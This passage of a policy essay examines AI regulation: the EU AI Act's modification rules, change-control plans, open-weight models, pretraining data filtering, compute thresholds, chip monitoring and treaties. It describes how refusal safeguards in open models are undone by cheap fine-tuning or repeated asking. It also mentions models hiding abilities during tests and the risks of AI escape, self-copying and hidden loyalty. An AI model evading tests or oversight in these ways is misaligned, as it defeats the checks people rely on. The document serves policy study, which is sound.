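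*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), applies the rule to invented cases. A retailer buys a system approved for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. If its staff also use the system to choose employees for promotion, feed it attendance records and add a feature that analyses videos of candidates, they have probably made a substantial modification. It is less clear whether they have made one if they only retrain the system on the past year's applications, which might slightly change how it treats different groups. They could also lower the score needed for the shortlist, which changes who gets an interview without changing any code.

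Developers can avoid some of this uncertainty by declaring changes in advance. Under the AI Act, if a system keeps learning after its release, changes that the developer planned and assessed at the first approval don't count as substantial. American law has had a similar rule for medical devices since December 2022. A manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), describing the changes it intends to make, how it will test them, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

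Such plans cover one product at a time, so they can miss an update's effects on other products. In another of CERRE's cases, a hospital uses one company's software to estimate the risk of surgery and another company's to monitor patients afterwards. The monitoring software raises the alarm sooner for patients whom the first program rated high-risk. The first company then updates its program under an approved plan, and the estimates for elderly patients become more accurate. But the monitoring software was tested with the old estimates, so it may now miss patients in trouble, even though nobody has changed it.

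A change plan for a chatbot could allow monthly retraining as long as each new version passes a test of its refusals. Suppose the test consists of 300 disguised requests for help with a weapon, and one dangerous answer means failure. A version that gives dangerous answers 1 percent of the time has about a 5 percent chance of passing by luck. If the developer tries 20 such versions and releases whichever one passes, the chance that at least one passes is about 64 percent. The plan should therefore require the developer to report every failed attempt and use new questions each time.

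The EU does not require general-purpose models to be certified, so they have no approval that a later change could void. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat everything a developer does to a model after pre-training starts as part of the same model's lifecycle. The developer must keep the model's documentation up to date and, for the riskiest models, keep assessing the risks.

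If another company modifies the model, the European Commission normally holds that company responsible as a developer only if the modification used more than a third as much computation as the original training. Even then, the company's duties cover only the modification. The Commission's *General FAQ* says that the guidelines are not legally binding and that most fine-tuning will fall below the limit.

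The limit spares small companies much paperwork, but it has little to do with whether a safeguard survives. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on 550 billion tokens, and their longest attempt to undo the safeguards used 305 million, or about 0.06 percent as many. The one-third limit is about 600 times higher. A rule based on results would be better. It could require anyone who offers a modified model to the public to repeat the original safety tests, however little computation the modification took. For refusals, that might mean asking the model a few hundred questions.

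### Copies that anyone can alter

A retesting rule won't constrain someone who downloads an open-weight model to misuse it. That person can leave out the filter and often undo the refusal training cheaply, and an off switch doesn't work on their copy. Testers at AISI found that the safeguards in recent open models barely hindered them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, and that the testers got past this by asking again a few times.

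Researchers have therefore looked for safeguards that last. The most promising is to remove dangerous material before training, so that the model never learns it. O'Brien and colleagues did this with a two-stage filter. The first stage searched every document for listed terms, such as "pathogen". Documents with at least two of these terms went to a small language model, which classified them as dangerous or as ordinary biology. Filtering took less than 1 percent as much computation as training. A stricter version skipped the second stage and removed every document the first stage had flagged, about 8 percent of the total.

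They then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, and asked them multiple-choice questions on harmless topics close to biological weapons. The filtered models did much worse on these than an unfiltered model, and about as well on other subjects. Further training on Wikipedia text didn't bring the knowledge back. The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of training on the forbidden topic, whereas a few hundred steps or fewer had consistently undone earlier safeguards.

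*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) reports that a training run of ten thousand steps takes about ten hours on a single high-end chip and costs about $50 at commercial rates. Money is therefore hardly an obstacle. The attacker still needs a suitable collection of dangerous documents and some skill in training models, and these may be much harder to get than $50.

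Maiwald and colleagues also tested filtering on models that work with proteins instead of words. Biologists use such models to design medicines, and developers usually publish the weights. The team trained models of different sizes on data without viral proteins. Filtering did more harm to the larger models' ability to predict the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but hardly affected their work on other proteins. Further training on the missing data restored the ability. This cost no more than about $80, even for the largest model, which had 3 billion weights.

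Larger models did take more computation to attack. Restoring general performance on viral proteins took roughly 50 times as much computation for the largest model as for one a twentieth of its size. Nobody has shown that the computation needed rises in the same way for leading language models, which are hundreds of times larger still, but if it does, filtering could put the attack beyond most amateurs.

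A filtered model can also use dangerous information that somebody gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models answered well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passage. This weakness matters most for agents that can search the web. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the passage doesn't gain much from having a model repeat it. That is reasonable for a single fact, but less so for a long project that requires the model to combine many facts.

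The Chinese company Moonshot tried filtering on a much larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. It removed hacking material from the training data and from the later practice tasks. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the model scored 81 percent on a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5 percent for a similar version without the removals. The filtered model still did better than its predecessor. Hacking is probably harder to filter out than virology because it relies on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. The two scores don't show how quickly further training would close the gap.

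A law could require developers to filter their training data, and an inspector could check by searching that data. Filtering would cost developers fairly little and give real protection against careless users and unskilled attackers. The evidence so far doesn't support treating a filtered model as permanently safe to publish.

### The case for open models and the case for limits

Open-weight models have large benefits. A hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patients' records to anyone. AISI points out that the developer can't change or withdraw a model that others depend on, and that some safety research requires the weights. Moonshot argues that open models let more organisations find and fix flaws in their own software, including old systems that get little attention. O'Brien and colleagues add that open models keep power over AI from concentrating in a few companies.

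EU law exempts open-source models from some paperwork, on the grounds that they help research and are more transparent, unless they are powerful enough to pose "systemic risk". The transparency is limited, because publishing a model's weights doesn't reveal what went into its training, as Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* points out.

The main reason for restricting open models is that a release can't be undone. A company that finds a dangerous flaw in a hosted model can repair it the same day or ban the people exploiting it. AISI says a company permanently loses these options when it releases the weights. How much this matters depends on what the model can do. The benefits of release clearly outweigh the risks if the model can only explain what is already in textbooks, but a single release of a model that can guide a beginner through making a pathogen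 would give that ability to every group that wants it.

Regulators could therefore decide model by model whether to allow open release. They could test what a model can do after a determined attempt to remove its safeguards, since attackers would use the model in that state. A model that failed could still be offered as a hosted service, and the developer could publish it later if defences had improved. AISI describes the time between the first closed model with a hacking skill and the first open one as a chance for defenders to repair their systems, so the delay itself has some value.

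### Whom the law covers

The AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt argued in *Nine ways to bias open-source AGI toward friendliness* (2012) that the law might never apply to AGI. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy's summary, they reasoned that no clear line separates AGI from narrower AI, and that attempts to draw one have failed. Because the idea is vague and the technology would be profitable in many industries, they thought governments were unlikely to regulate it over speculative long-term risks.

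Lawmakers have since avoided the problem by using computing power and revenue instead of a definition. The EU presumes that a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can produce language, or turn text into images or video. Its threshold for systemic risk is 10^25 operations. A developer can estimate the number of operations before training begins, and must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the higher threshold.

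Both presumptions have exceptions. A model trained with 10^24 operations that can only transcribe speech isn't general-purpose, despite its size. The Commission can also decide that a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk because it is as capable as the leading ones. The operation count settles most cases quickly, and officials can correct the result in the others.

*The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome (a lawyer's take)* argues that a ban on AGI will fail unless it defines what it bans, and that the definition should use precise, measurable thresholds instead of outcomes such as human extinction. The paper is sceptical of limits on computing power because company lawyers will look for ways around them, just as they help multinationals avoid tax legally. Nuclear treaties offer a better model because they use quantities, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium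 or a missile that carries 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, instead of simply banning whatever might end humanity. For AI, the equivalent might be a demonstrated ability to copy itself to other machines or to acquire resources without help.

These abilities are much closer to what people fear than a count of operations is. But they are harder to measure than plutonium, which an inspector can weigh, because a model may hide an ability during a test. A developer also can't know before training whether its model will be able to copy itself. The two kinds of threshold therefore work best together, with computing power determining who must submit a model for testing and the test results determining which rules apply to it.

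### Finding unregistered training

Some developers might train a large model and tell nobody. They would still need chips, so many proposals start with controlling those. The physicist Anthony Aguirre argues in Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* that computing hardware is easier to control than software, because it is expensive, hard to make and easy to count. Only a few companies produce the most advanced chips, so a government could track the chips from the factory to the data centre. The chips could also be designed to report their location, or to connect only to chips on an approved list.

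In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check what registered chips had been used for. Each chip would occasionally store a fingerprint of the weights it was helping to train. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, and the owner would have to produce training records that accounted for the fingerprints. The inspectors could re-run parts of the training to check the records. Later proposals add other evidence, such as attestation by the chips, electricity use and reports from whistleblowers, so that anyone cheating would have to defeat several checks at once.

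A large training run is hard to hide from such a system. Suppose a developer secretly trains a model with 10^26 operations, the threshold in several American proposals. The developer would need about 29,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at 40 percent of their top speed for 100 days. They would draw about 40 megawatts, as much as a town of about 30,000 homes. If the country had a million registered chips, inspectors who examined 100 of them at random would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one used in the run.

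Cheaper training undermines this. The table is based on the assumptions that the computation needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds every year and that chip speed doubles every two years.

| Years from now | Operations needed for the same ability | Chips needed for 100 days | Chips to inspect, out of a million, for a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 29,000 | 100 |
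| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1,600 | 1,900 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 90 | 33,000 |

After four years, the developer could fit the chips into a few rooms of an office building. Lawmakers would also have to lower the threshold from 10^26 to about 10^24 operations to cover the same ability, and the law would then apply to many more harmless projects. Aguirre acknowledges that faster chips and better algorithms will make limits on computing power harder to maintain. But the most capable models usually come from the largest runs, which will stay visible. A government that monitors chips can therefore tell when a new level of ability is about to appear, even if monitoring can't stop others from reaching that level later.

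Developers can also save computation through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to improve its own Kimi K3 model, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had access to advanced Nvidia chips under US export controls. If so, a register of lawful buyers would have missed those chips.

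### Developers in other countries

Even perfect monitoring at home doesn't reveal what happens abroad. Sotala and Yampolskiy warned that regulation of AGI would have to be global, because a single country that refused to cooperate might cause a catastrophe. The country that built AGI first could gain a huge economic and military advantage, so limits in one country might encourage others to go faster. They also cited the economist James Miller's fear that a country losing the race might launch a nuclear attack to stop the winner.

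The legal scholar John McGinnis concluded in 2010 that governments should fund research into safe AGI instead of regulating it. *Regulation and AI Risk*, a page on the forum LessWrong by Kaj_Sotala, Niremetal and John_Maxwell, describes a related proposal by Kaushal and Nolan. Because regulation would give a speed advantage to any project willing to evade it, Kaushal and Nolan wanted the government to fund AGI projects that met its criteria, possibly on the scale of the Manhattan Project. This funding would give safe developers a head start.

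McGinnis also believed that researchers could build AGI in a garage, which would make a ban impossible to enforce. So far he has been wrong, because a few companies with enormous data centres build the leading models. Matthew Scherer, who proposed the certification agency, expected this and argued that the role of large companies would make AI easier to regulate. Most of the companies that build the leading models are American, so one country's law could cover most of those models.

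Chinese open-weight models are not far behind closed ones. AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched the hacking skills of closed models from four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses outside data to put the gap in general capabilities at four to eight months. But the newest closed models have pulled ahead on some skills. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American study, placed Kimi K3, Moonshot's July model, significantly below them. In one set of 41 tasks involving a component of the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never ran its own code, while the best closed models did so in 20 on average, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the tasks.

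These gaps make the objection about a single outside country stronger for some dangers than for others. If the danger is that criminals will misuse a model, an American law that requires refusals helps for only a few months, until somebody abroad publishes an equally capable model that doesn't refuse. The law matters more if the danger is that the first AGI escapes human control, because it covers the companies most likely to build that AGI. It would still have to avoid slowing those companies so much that a less careful developer overtook them.

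China also has some AI rules of its own. Its standard already requires chatbots to refuse certain questions, and in October 2026 its government proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malicious software. Moonshot said it had filtered Kimi K3.1 Pro because it did not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". These steps may reflect Chinese interests more than a wish to cooperate, but a country that fears attacks on its power stations has a reason to want safeguards everywhere.

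A government has some power over foreign developers even without a treaty. The EU applies its rules to any company that offers a general-purpose model there, and usually requires foreign companies to appoint a representative in the EU. If a developer clearly excludes the EU from its market but another company builds the model into a product for Europeans, the second company takes on the developer's duties. The EU can fine these companies or order a model off the market. It can't recall copies that people have already downloaded, or force a foreign laboratory with no European business to respond to its requests.

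Sotala and Yampolskiy also worried that developers who think the rules are a nuisance and the dangers exaggerated may follow only the letter of the law, which could happen within a single country too. There are small signs of this already, such as ByteDance selling a legally permitted exemption from the visible labels that Chinese law otherwise requires. Moonshot's filtering is a sign of the opposite, since the company presented it as its own choice. Although regulators can't make engineers care, they can reduce the rewards of evasion by testing results and changing the tests often.

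The two men still supported regulation in general, because they considered an arms race one of the worst possible outcomes. McGinnis's alternative, public funding, doesn't prevent one either, because it gives no control over a company that declines the money, and by 2026 the leading companies hardly need it. Funding is more useful alongside regulation, because a law can't require a lasting safeguard that nobody has invented. Several of the researchers behind *Deep Ignorance* worked at AISI, which the British government funds.

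A treaty would deal with the outside country directly, but the proposals differ widely on how strict it should be. Aguirre would start with a worldwide limit of 10^27 operations for any model. A draft treaty that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, published in November 2025 would ban training above 10^24 operations, a thousandth of Aguirre's limit. It would also require monitoring of every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips. That would cover the 90-chip project in the table, but inspectors would have to keep track of small computer rooms all over the world.

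Goertzel and Pitt expected governments to take such a treaty seriously only after an "AGI Sputnik", an achievement that convinced the public that AGI was possible. They feared that AGI might then arrive before the negotiators had finished. The negotiators would have less to do if chip registers and inspection methods already existed, which is a reason to develop them before anyone has agreed on the limits.

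Governments will also hesitate to let foreign inspectors into their most valuable data centres. Carl Shulman, whose work Sotala and Yampolskiy discuss, suggested using AI inspectors that could see everything but report only violations. Neither side would have to reveal its secrets to the other. But both would need to be sure that the inspecting AI had no hidden loyalty to whoever built it, which no auditor can yet establish for any model.
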